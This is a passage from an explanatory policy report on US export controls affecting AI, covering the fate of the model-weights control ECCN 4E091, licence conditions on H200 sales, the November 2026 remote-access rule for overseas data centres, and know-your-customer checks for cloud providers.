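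The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for any necessary licence or tell the customer to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not prohibit the service or require the provider to track the weights afterwards. In its explanation, BIS discussed US providers and the US subsidiaries of foreign companies, but the red flag was worded broadly enough to include foreign customers without a US subsidiary.

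### Twenty-two months on the books

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Kessler, the head of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

The department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted to keep the United States at the forefront of AI. According to the risk-data company Kharon, it also objected that the rule damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and US allies. Microsoft, for example, had argued that limits on chips for countries such as Poland and Switzerland would push them towards Chinese suppliers. Anthropic defended the rule and wanted parts of it tightened,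 arguing that the United States needed to protect its lead in computing power.

Most of this argument was about chips and the ranking of countries. The department's objections would have supported lengthening the list of trusted countries at least as well as ending the weight control. The main reason to keep that control was its security conditions, because a licence requirement alone does not stop theft, but a secure data centre makes it harder. The main reason to drop it was that BIS itself expected increasingly powerful models to keep coming from abroad, so the control could delay the spread of a given capability but probably not prevent it.

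The announcement did not repeal anything. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had planned to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and replace them with something simpler.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the Commerce Department could do this. The department replied that it had only begun the repeal process and was using its ordinary discretion over enforcement. GAO's decision of 12 May, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), accepted that the planned repeal was not yet final. But it found that the blanket refusal to enforce was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress before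 it took effect. The Diffusion Rule remained law in the meantime, and the official online edition of the regulations still contained red flag 28 in April 2026. The law firm Pillsbury noted that this left companies to decide for themselves how much risk to take.

The November 2026 rule on remote access removed 4E091, 22 months after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created it. BIS presented the removal as formalising the May 2025 decision, and its press release on the rule does not mention weights.

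### Classification or condition?

An export classification applies to the item itself, so anyone who holds weights classified under 4E091 needs permission to export them, even if they know nothing about the chips used to train them or the company that bought those chips. A licence condition, by contrast, applies only if someone has accepted it. One example is clause (vii) of the January 2026 certification, which restricts transfers of weights trained on licensed H200s.

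| | ECCN 4E091 | Clause (vii) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exclusions | Any model trained on the licensed chips |
| Who must comply | Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers the weights | The cloud operator and perhaps its tenants, with the exporter vouching for them |
| The developer publishes the weights | Allowed | Probably a breach unless BIS authorises it |
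| A restricted party uses the model over a network | Not covered | Forbidden |
| A second model learns from the first one's answers | The training of both may count | Probably not covered if the second model trains on other chips |

Suppose an employee of the third company in the Shanghai example copies the weights and sells them to a firm in Vietnam. If the model is large enough, classifying its weights as a controlled export makes the sale illegal without a licence. A condition on the chip export licence probably doesn't make the sale illegal, because neither the employee nor the buyer has promised BIS anything.

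A classification also covers models trained on chips that never came with conditions, such as smuggled chips or those bought before the controls began. It also covers weights held by American laboratories, including many that BIS most wanted to protect. Clause (vii) does not cover those weights because it applies only to chips licensed for China and Macau.

The licence condition covers models of any size, including the many that were too small for 4E091. It also gives operators that want more chips a reason to keep their promises, because they can be refused further supplies. A buyer in Vietnam who wants nothing from Washington has much less reason to obey an export classification of the weights.

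### What still covers weights

An item removed from the control list can still be subject to the EAR, which also cover unlisted items of US origin. BIS had classified weights as technology, which the EAR generally define as information needed to develop, produce or use something. Weights fit that definition awkwardly because they are a working part of the product, not instructions for making it. But if they count as either technology or software, unpublished American weights are now probably EAR99, the classification for unlisted items that are subject to the EAR.

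On that reading, an American developer could sell the weights of its best model to an ordinary software company in Shenzhen without a licence. It would still need a licence to send them to embargoed destinations such as Iran or to many companies on the Entity List, or for uses such as weapons of mass destruction. BIS can also write to an individual company to require a licence for certain end uses or users, as it did with Nvidia in 2022 for two of its chips.

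Weights that a Chinese company trains in China are not of US origin, and the product rule for weights applied only to items in 4E091, so it covers nothing without that entry. BIS has separate product rules for some companies on the Entity List, which cover certain foreign goods made in plants with US-derived equipment. It could argue, as it did in 2025, that a data centre is such a plant, but the argument would be quite weak without a rule that mentions weights.

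For most Chinese models trained on licensed H200s, this leaves clause (vii) as the main US restriction on the weights. Removing 4E091 has also made the clause harder to apply. The clause allows some transfers with "authorization from BIS", and while 4E091 existed, a company could have applied for an ordinary licence to transfer a large model. Now the weights may not be subject to the EAR, so BIS would probably have to authorise a transfer by amending the chip licence or writing a letter.

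Removing 4E091 also leaves the EAR without a definition of "model weights", because its list of definitions only referred the reader to that entry. The entry also contained the rules on fine-tuning and distillation, which could have helped settle what "trained on" means in clause (vii). BIS could restore the definitions without reinstating the control.

### Publication and free speech

Published information is generally outside the EAR. Technology or software counts as published when anyone can obtain it and pass it on without restriction, for instance from a public website. BIS relied on this principle when it left open models out of 4E091. However, the principle is part of BIS's own regulations and has exceptions. Some published encryption software and certain files for making guns with a 3D printer remain subject to the EAR. BIS could try to write a similar exception for weights.

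A control on model weights would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to post encryption source code on the internet. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that his code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking). The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before there was a new ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

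Weights are harder to classify as speech than source code is. A programmer can learn an author's ideas by reading source code, but no person wrote the weights, and nobody can read 70 billion numbers that way. However, researchers publish weights so that others can study a model and check claims about it, which is a normal form of scientific communication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

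In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly and that courts must be able to review the decision promptly. Export licensing fits these requirements poorly because the export control statute exempts BIS's decisions from most of the usual judicial review. A licence requirement for publishing weights in the United States would therefore be open to challenge even if a court doubted whether weights are speech.

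These objections have less force against clause (vii), although it probably forbids publication. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a data-centre operator in Shanghai could not invoke the First Amendment. American researchers who wanted to download the model might have a better claim, since in 1965 the court recognised a right to receive publications from abroad. If the operator published the weights anyway, a ruling would hardly matter to the researchers, because they would already have the file. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights on publication and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Clause (vii) would therefore have to take effect before the operator or its tenant uploads the file.

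## When does renting out chips abroad need a licence?

Until November 2026, a company abroad could usually rent out AI chips over a network without a US export licence, even to customers who could not buy the same chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. An advisory opinion is BIS's written answer to a company that asks how the rules apply to its business.

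The reasoning is that exporting means shipping or transmitting an item, and a provider that rents out a machine sends no controlled item, because the machine stays in its rack. The customer owns the data that the machine processes, and if sending that data across a border is an export, the customer is the exporter. A provider that also sent controlled software or technical manuals would be exporting those.

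This position fits badly with controls on AI chips. BIS restricts the H200 because of its computing power, and a customer who rents the chip gets all of that power. Seven months after the first chip controls, *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, pointed out that the controls did not cover cloud services. It said Chinese firms might commonly use overseas clouds if the chips available in China fell far enough behind.

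### Who could buy and who could rent

The October 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, wherever their data centres were. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider with servers in a third country.

The AI Diffusion Rule later moved the part of this requirement covering the fastest chips into another section of the EAR, as part of the worldwide licence requirement that BIS then declined to enforce. Companies asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026, BIS replied in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the older requirement still applied. The guidance also assured "bona fide" data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using, storing or servicing their chips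 because of it, "until further notice".

The 2023 requirement depends on who receives the chips. TechSpot explains that a Malaysian company could still buy them and rent them to Alibaba. BIS required licences for some training with a military or intelligence purpose, but not for training an ordinary commercial model.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese companies seem to have relied mainly on remote access to Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. BIS could have restricted this by attaching conditions to chip export licences, but historically had not, probably because it did not see remote access as an imminent threat. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a December report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, which found that data centres in the United States supply about 13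 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips. The rest comes from data centres in other countries.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that remote access was "a feature of the last policy" and not a loophole. The record mostly supports him, because BIS had published its position 17 years earlier and knew how Chinese companies were using it.

### The Remote Access Security Act

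The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, lets BIS control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to that list. The bill defines remote access roughly as a foreign person's access to an item under US export jurisdiction through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than where the item is. The definition does not depend on which country the chip is in, so BIS could control how a foreign person in Beijing uses a chip in Texas.

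The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Its sponsor is Michael Lawler, the New York Republican who had complained that physical export controls missed remote access. The Senate had not passed it by early December. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) thought it likely that this bill or a similar one would move forward, in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, a mid-November article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Even if the bill became law, BIS would have to write a rule using the new power before anyone needed a licence under it.

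Chinese companies sought computing capacity abroad before it was clear whether renting it out would need a licence. Reuters reported on 12 November that one major Chinese cloud provider had discussed locking in overseas capacity and that others had contacted data-centre operators about reserving it. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) points out that the report relies on three unnamed people.

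### What section 744.24 requires

BIS issued its own rule four days later, without the new power. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which applies immediately and is open to public comment afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS described the rule in its press release as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

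Under the main provision, a new section 744.24 of the EAR, a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they are for a data centre that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to or for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The data centre can be in any foreign country. BIS decides applications case by case.

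"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. Access can be direct or indirect, so an operator in Johor that rents chips to a Singaporean reseller has to count the reseller's Chinese customers. The words "or for" presumably cover a contractor that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf without giving the company a login.

According to Morrison Foerster, the section covers chips in entry 3A090 (except high-bandwidth memory, which is listed separately) and computers in entry 4A090. It also covers related products in other entries that contain such chips, and the associated software and technology.

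Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness if a company deliberately ignores facts or avoids learning them. An exporter that ships 5,000 chips to a new company whose only announced customer is ByteDance would struggle to claim that it didn't know who would use them just because it never asked. The test applies at the time of the transaction, so an exporter that had no reason to expect a Chinese customer does not break the rule if one starts renting the chips two years later.

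Whoever changes the chips' end user or end use is then responsible for getting any licence needed. The EAR call such a change within one foreign country an in-country transfer, so a chip can be "transferred" without being moved. Suppose a Malaysian operator has 2,000 H200s in Johor and rents 700 to Alibaba and the rest to Malaysian banks. Alibaba's share has a TPP of about 11.1 million, which is below the threshold. If Tencent then replaces a bank as the renter of 100 chips, the Chinese companies' share rises to about 12.7 million, which is above the threshold, and the operator needs a licence for the change of use. It needs one even if it was not a party to the original export, for example because it bought the data centre from someone else.

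The usual exclusion for foreign products with a small share of US content (the *de minimis* rule) does not apply. Morrison Foerster describes the new control as "see-through", meaning that a covered chip stays under BIS's authority even when it is put into a server made in another country.

Operators also have to add up the computing power of "linked data centers", which are networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if their only links are digital. An operator therefore cannot stay below the threshold by splitting one tenant's chips between two connected buildings. Large cloud companies routinely connect their sites, and Morrison Foerster suggests that they consider keeping the computing power for customers from D:5 countries and Macau separate from the rest.

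BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as the software an online shop or social network uses to choose what to show each user, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption is important to ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations. It may be hard to enforce, because ByteDance also develops language models, which can run on the same chips. An operator would need a way to check what its tenant was running, or would have to trust the tenant.

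A data centre that was already providing significant computing power to these customers before the rule was published has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise, it will "face future export restrictions". The usual penalties for breaking a licence requirement are fines and prison. The rule probably departs from them because keeping an existing tenant involves no export, reexport or transfer for BIS to license, but BIS can still refuse the operator more chips. Companies that rushed to reserve capacity therefore gained only a few months from an early contract, at least where the operator wants to keep buying from Nvidia.

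### Is remote access now an export?

The rule requires a licence for moving chips or changing their use, and future remote access is the reason for the requirement. Wiley's lawyers read it similarly, as narrowing BIS's old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it. Some press accounts describe the rule as broader or narrower than it is. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, reports that BIS now treats remote access to powerful AI chips "as an export", which the rule does not do.

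*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly describes the restrictions as covering sales to data centres "in arms-embargoed nations". The licence requirement depends on where a data centre's customers have their headquarters. A data centre in Norway can therefore need a licence, while one in China might not if all its tenants were German, although shipping the chips to China would need a licence anyway.

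Whether a licence is needed in the cases below depends on the difference between licensing chips and licensing access to them. In each row of the table, the tenant is a Chinese company that trains language models.

| The rental | Does section 744.24 require a licence? |
|---|---|
| 1,000 H200s on their way to Norway for this tenant | Yes, for the shipment |
| 1,000 H200s that served Norwegian banks until this tenant took over | Yes, for the change of use |
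| 1,000 H200s in Norway that this tenant has rented since 2025 | Yes, by 17 February 2027, on pain of future export restrictions |
| 700 H200s in Norway, with no other tenants from D:5 countries or Macau | No |
| 1,000 H200s in Texas | No |

If remote access were itself an export, the Texan operator would need a licence too, and BIS would not have needed to threaten existing operators with the loss of future chips.

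### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

An operator can provide 757 H200s to these customers without a licence, and the 758th takes it over the limit (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96). If 758 of them run at 40 per cent of their dense 16-bit speed, they perform

758 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

The former control on model weights, ECCN 4E091, began at 10²⁶ operations. To reach that number, the 758 chips would need

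10²⁶ ÷ (3.0 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about 10.6 years. Training at 8-bit precision could roughly halve the time, but nobody would spend five years training one model either.

It takes far fewer of the newer Blackwell chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia sells a rack with 72 of them, each with a TPP of about 40,000, so four racks total 11.5 million and five total 14.4 million. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. By industry standards, that is true if Chinese customers rent most of the centre, but one with 50 racks and a single small Chinese tenant stays below the threshold.

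Still, a good deal of training is possible below it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that attracted worldwide attention when it came out in December 2024, uses 37 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula that takes

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

which 757 H200s could do in about 127 days. The leading models of late 2026 take far more, so the threshold probably does obstruct the training of a new frontier model. It does much less to stop a company from training a specialised model or fine-tuning a large one.

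The threshold also takes no account of how long a rental lasts, because TPP measures speed. A tenant who rents 10,000 H200s for three days is far above the threshold but gets only about 10²⁴ operations. Renting 757 H200s for a year provides more than nine times as many and needs no licence.

It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in another. Ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H200s each would together exceed the limit, though each alone would be far below it. The word "aggregate" favours adding the customers' computing power together, as in the Johor example, and a cautious operator would do so. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of counting to be key topics in the public comments.

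### Licences for five more countries

Under the second part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even for a data centre with no Chinese customers. BIS chose these countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that someone there may send the chips on to China. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. An earlier draft reportedly also listed Norway and South Africa (황, 2026, *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*, a Korean news report).

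Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are excluded from the country licence requirement, as long as the exporter reports the transactions. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. Microsoft can thus equip a data centre in Johor without a country licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. The exclusion does not extend to section 744.24, so Microsoft would still need a licence to rent 1,000 of those H200s to Alibaba.

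The two requirements can apply to the same shipment for different reasons. A Malaysian operator that serves only local hospitals needs a country licence for its chips. If it later rents enough of them to Chinese companies, the change of use also falls under section 744.24. In Japan, which is not on the list, only the second requirement would apply.

BIS also warned that if governments tolerate evasion, it may restrict imports from their countries, impose new licence requirements, lower their standing in the US export control system or put companies there on the Entity List. Singapore's government responded that the city is a "trusted international business hub" and does not condone companies that use their association with it to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The government was also talking to US officials about the details.

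### What the rule leaves open

The most obvious gap is for chips that stay in the United States. Moving a chip from a warehouse in California to a data centre in Texas is neither an export, which leaves the country, nor an in-country transfer, which takes place within a foreign country. Chinese companies can rent the chip there, and they can also build their own US data centres and use them from abroad, as *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out.

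ByteDance probably accounts for most of this use. The Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates that by the end of 2026 ByteDance will be renting the equivalent of 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from US cloud providers. At a TPP of 40,000 each, their combined TPP would be 2.4 billion, which is 200 times the threshold for a data centre abroad. If ByteDance could use them all for one training run, at 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than three weeks.

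That estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 10,000 to 200,000 chips. The rentals may also be spread over many sites, and some may be unrelated to ByteDance's AI laboratories. Rogelberg notes that ByteDance still owns 19.9 per cent of TikTok's US business. But even 10,000 chips would be 33 times the foreign threshold.

Chinese companies have so far done most of their renting in third countries. The Carnegie Endowment suggests they know how much more easily Washington can collect intelligence inside the United States. This is an argument for leaving rentals on US soil unlicensed, since US agencies can watch a tenant in Texas more closely than one in Johor. The argument is weaker if nobody is watching, and watching does not stop the tenant from training a strong model. With fewer places to rent in Southeast Asia, more Chinese companies may accept the risk of being watched in the United States.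 To require licences for ordinary commercial rentals on US soil, BIS would probably need the Remote Access Security Act.

Renting below the threshold leaves a second gap. A Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of 20 operators, or 14,000 in total. It would struggle to train one large model on them, because chips in training constantly exchange data and the connections between distant sites are slow. Running a finished model across the sites is much easier, since each site can answer different users' questions. If the company spreads this work with its own software, BIS could argue that the data centres are "linked". But the operators may not know of one another, and without knowledge of the links they would not need a licence. This gap matters because BIS says it wants to prevent the running of advanced models as well as their training.

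The third gap is that section 744.24 does not restrict the export of the weights after training. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model on 700 H200s in Johor and downloads it to Shenzhen. A model the size of Llama 2 70B, at 140 gigabytes, would take about 20 minutes to download at one gigabit per second. Clause (vii) does not cover the chips in Johor, and ECCN 4E091 no longer exists.

BIS can deal with part of this problem when it licenses a large rental. It reviews these applications case by case, so it could approve one on condition that the weights stay in the data centre or go only to named recipients. It cannot set such conditions on rentals that need no licence, or on models that Chinese companies finished abroad before the rule took effect.

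### Objections, replies and early effects

The best argument against restricting rentals is that they are a fairly safe way of selling to China. The chips stay in a third country, where the operator can cut off a tenant overnight, which would not be possible if the chips were in Shanghai. Nvidia and its customers also earn money that might otherwise go to Chinese chipmakers. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary on a Wall Street Journal investigation of Malaysian data centres, argues that the US government chose this system for good reasons. Patel and colleagues support some restrictions but warn that "poorly shaped ones are damaging to US interests".

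BIS replies that the rule is "a logical extension of existing controls", because a Chinese company that needs a licence to receive the chips should not get the same computing power by renting them. Huang made this easier to argue when he told the Senate that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them. Cutting off a customer also achieves little once it has downloaded the trained model's weights.

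Both sides have a point, but the argument for rentals is stronger for inference than for training. A company that serves its chatbot from Johor needs the chips every day, so the operator keeps its leverage, whereas a company that trains a model there needs them for only a few months and keeps the model afterwards. Section 744.24 treats the two alike. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may now train at home and run their models overseas. This would leave the operators with the business that is easier to control, if BIS licenses it.

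Another objection is that the rule's exclusion for US-headquartered companies gives them an advantage over local operators in all five countries, including operators that have never had a Chinese customer. Defenders of the exclusion can correctly answer that BIS has more power over an American parent company than over a new firm in Johor.

Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could end Southeast Asia's data-centre boom. Garcia Herrero says Chinese firms dominate the rental market there, and she expects the new data centres' financiers to lose out along with the tenants.

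Nanos and colleagues, citing the Korean outlet Chosun Biz, report that Nvidia quickly responded by telling its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

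The amount of rental business lost is harder to estimate. Nanos and colleagues mention at least $11 billion of trade in 2026, but this figure comes from customs statistics and includes servers that went directly into China, so it does not measure lost rentals. AIAIAI.FYI reports a closer measure, a SemiAnalysis figure of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. That figure combines delays with cancellations, however, and some of the delayed business may resume once BIS starts granting licences.

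Section 744.24 cannot explain all of it either. The five-country requirement arrived on the same day and affects operators without Chinese tenants, and the Megaspeed scandal had already made suppliers and banks nervous. SemiAnalysis itself does not seem to expect Chinese demand abroad to collapse. Rogelberg cites its forecast that the largest Chinese cloud companies will double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029.

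## What must a cloud provider know about its customers?

An operator abroad must know where its customers are headquartered to tell whether it needs a licence under section 744.24, and it finds this out through know-your-customer (KYC) checks. No US law requires every cloud provider to carry out these checks, although the certification for H200 sales to China requires them and BIS expects them of anyone who deals in advanced chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a general KYC duty for US cloud companies, but it has not brought that duty into force.

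### An idea from banking

Much of the thinking on this question goes back to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). At the time, US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting their most advanced chips. Microsoft had already called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and Egan and Heim worked out how they might operate, using US banks as a model.

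Banks must identify their customers and those customers' owners, examine risky customers more closely, keep monitoring accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. The results have been mixed. Regulators did not enforce the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, but so did evasion. Some customers avoided the requirement to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day by splitting larger sums across several days or accounts, which is known as structuring. The checks are also expensive. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022.

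Egan and Heim wanted to avoid most of that cost by checking only customers that used about as much computing as it took to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4. A provider can work this out from its bills, because it charges by the chip-hour. A common estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An H200 running at 40 per cent of its dense 16-bit speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a customer would reach GPT-4's level after

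2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (1.4 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 14 million chip-hours,

or 58 days on 10,000 chips. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, which this customer would reach after about 29 and 47 days.

They opposed a general ban on Chinese customers, partly because a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time and partly because a ban might drive Chinese companies to build up their own industry. Instead, they proposed requiring a licence for companies on the Entity List that wanted more computing than the threshold. The November 2026 rule covers far more customers because it also applies to those that are not on a list.

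### One application, step by step

In this invented example, an operator in Johor rents 300 H200s to Chinese companies. A company in Singapore then asks to rent another 600 for six months. If the Singapore company is independent, the operator can accept without a licence under section 744.24. If its ultimate parent is in Shanghai, the operator would be providing 900 H200s to Chinese customers, 143 more than it may provide without a licence.

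The operator first establishes who the applicant is. It can ask for proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the directors' names, and compare them with the public company register. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also recommends getting a copy of a new customer's business licence. It lists warning signs such as a virtual office, little online presence, or suspicious differences between the English and foreign-language versions of a website. A shell company, which exists on paper but has no real business, can pass these checks because its documents are genuine and anyone can buy a website. BIS also suggests checking whether the company was founded after the October 2022 chip controls, but by now so were many honest AI start-ups.

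To identify a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, the operator can demand a chart of the corporate group, audited accounts and a signed statement. BIS treats a refusal to give this information as a red flag. An ordinary subsidiary is easy to classify because the parent appears in its accounts, but a company may have moved its head office from Hangzhou to Singapore on paper while its founders and most of its engineers stayed in Hangzhou. A cautious operator would treat that company as Chinese.

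A company without a parent still has owners. Egan and Heim use the Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, a person who has substantial control of a company or holds at least 25 per cent of it. Five shareholders with 20 per cent each fall below that threshold, even if they are secretly acting for the same person. The operator can ask for the full list of shareholders and their identity documents, but a nominee, who holds shares on someone else's behalf, will look like the real owner. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US register of beneficial owners would help. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners, so the register is of little use for identifying who owns a Delaware shell company.

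Screening means comparing all these names with the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines the Entity List with sanctions and other lists. Software does this in seconds, but it can miss a match because a Chinese name can be written in Latin letters in several ways, and a listed company can set up a new subsidiary that is on no list. BIS therefore recommends comparing addresses too, and a customer that shares a building with a listed company deserves a closer look.

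Next, the operator asks what the chips are for. The applicant might say that it is training a translation model for shipping companies. The operator can judge whether 600 chips is a sensible number for that, but it cannot easily check whether the answer is true. Cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' data, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look. They do know how a customer wants its chips connected, which can suggest whether the customer is training a model or running one.

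When asked about its purpose, a reseller can truthfully say that it rents to others without revealing who they are or what they use the chips for. BIS recommends that such a customer attest that it does not let companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau train AI models on the chips. It should also pass the EAR's requirements on to its own customers. The operator in Johor still has only the reseller's name on record and has to trust the reseller about who else uses the chips.

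The volume of computing is hard to fake because the operator measures it, but a customer can split its order. It might rent 200 chips under each of three company names, or from each of three operators. An operator can search its own records for accounts that share a director, a bank account or an internet address. It cannot see its competitors' records, and antitrust law may restrict what operators can tell one another. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing any others.

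All this information goes out of date. If a group in Shanghai buys the Singaporean company in the third month, the operator's Chinese customers will account for 900 chips instead of 300, although the same people are using the same machines. The operator may not hear of the sale unless the contract requires the customer to report it. The contract can also let the operator repeat the checks at renewal and suspend the service if the customer does not cooperate. Between renewals, the operator can watch for sudden growth in use or regular log-ins from Shenzhen, though a customer can disguise where it is connecting from.

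### The 2024 proposal for US cloud companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have made many of these checks compulsory for US providers of IaaS. The proposed rule implemented two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, addressed foreign hackers who rent American servers, launch an attack and move to other servers before investigators can trace them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, extended the requirements to AI training and added a duty to make foreign resellers check their customers.

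Nixon Peabody (2024) pointed out that the rule would not have been part of the EAR. It could therefore have applied whether or not renting out a chip counts as an export, and could have covered chips that never left the United States.

Each provider would have had to write a customer identification program for collecting every customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and for verifying the identity of foreign customers and their foreign beneficial owners. The Commerce Department left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome. Providers could have chosen their own methods as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. They would have had to keep the records for two years after a customer last used or closed its account, and tell the department each year how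 often they had failed to verify someone.

The proposal would have allowed a provider to work only with foreign resellers that ran a similar program, and given it 30 days to drop one that did not. But it did not count a US provider's foreign subsidiaries as US providers, so an American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary renting out chips in Johor would have had no duty of its own to identify its customers.

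The rule would also have required a provider to tell the department when it knew, or had reason to know, that a transaction could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have identified the customer and disclosed that the training run existed. The department did not say how large a model had to be to trigger a report, and planned to set and update the technical conditions separately.

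The government would have learned from such a report about some of the Chinese training runs in places like Texas, where section 744.24 does not apply, but the report would not have stopped anyone from training a model.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, according to Gibson Dunn's *Two Weeks In*. This removed the basis for the training reports and the reseller duties, but not for the identity checks, which rest on Trump's own 2021 order. Public comment on the proposal closed on 29 April 2024, and *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's online tracker of regulation, shows no later step. The proposal could still help to interpret the H200 rule, which does not define IaaS. The proposed definition covers services on which customers can run software "that is not predefined", so it would exclude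 a laboratory that only sells answers from its own model.

### Training for weapons and intelligence agencies

On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published its guidance on diversion together with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025). The policy statement explains when the existing controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence can apply to AI training. BIS may require a licence if a company knows that a model is for such a use or user and does one of the following:

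- It ships advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau.
- It lets chips that are already abroad go over to such training.
- It is a "U.S. person" and supports the training with any kind of service or work.

The last item does not depend on moving a chip, so it can apply to a cloud company in Texas or an American engineer in Johor. Unlike section 744.24, these controls set no minimum amount of computing.

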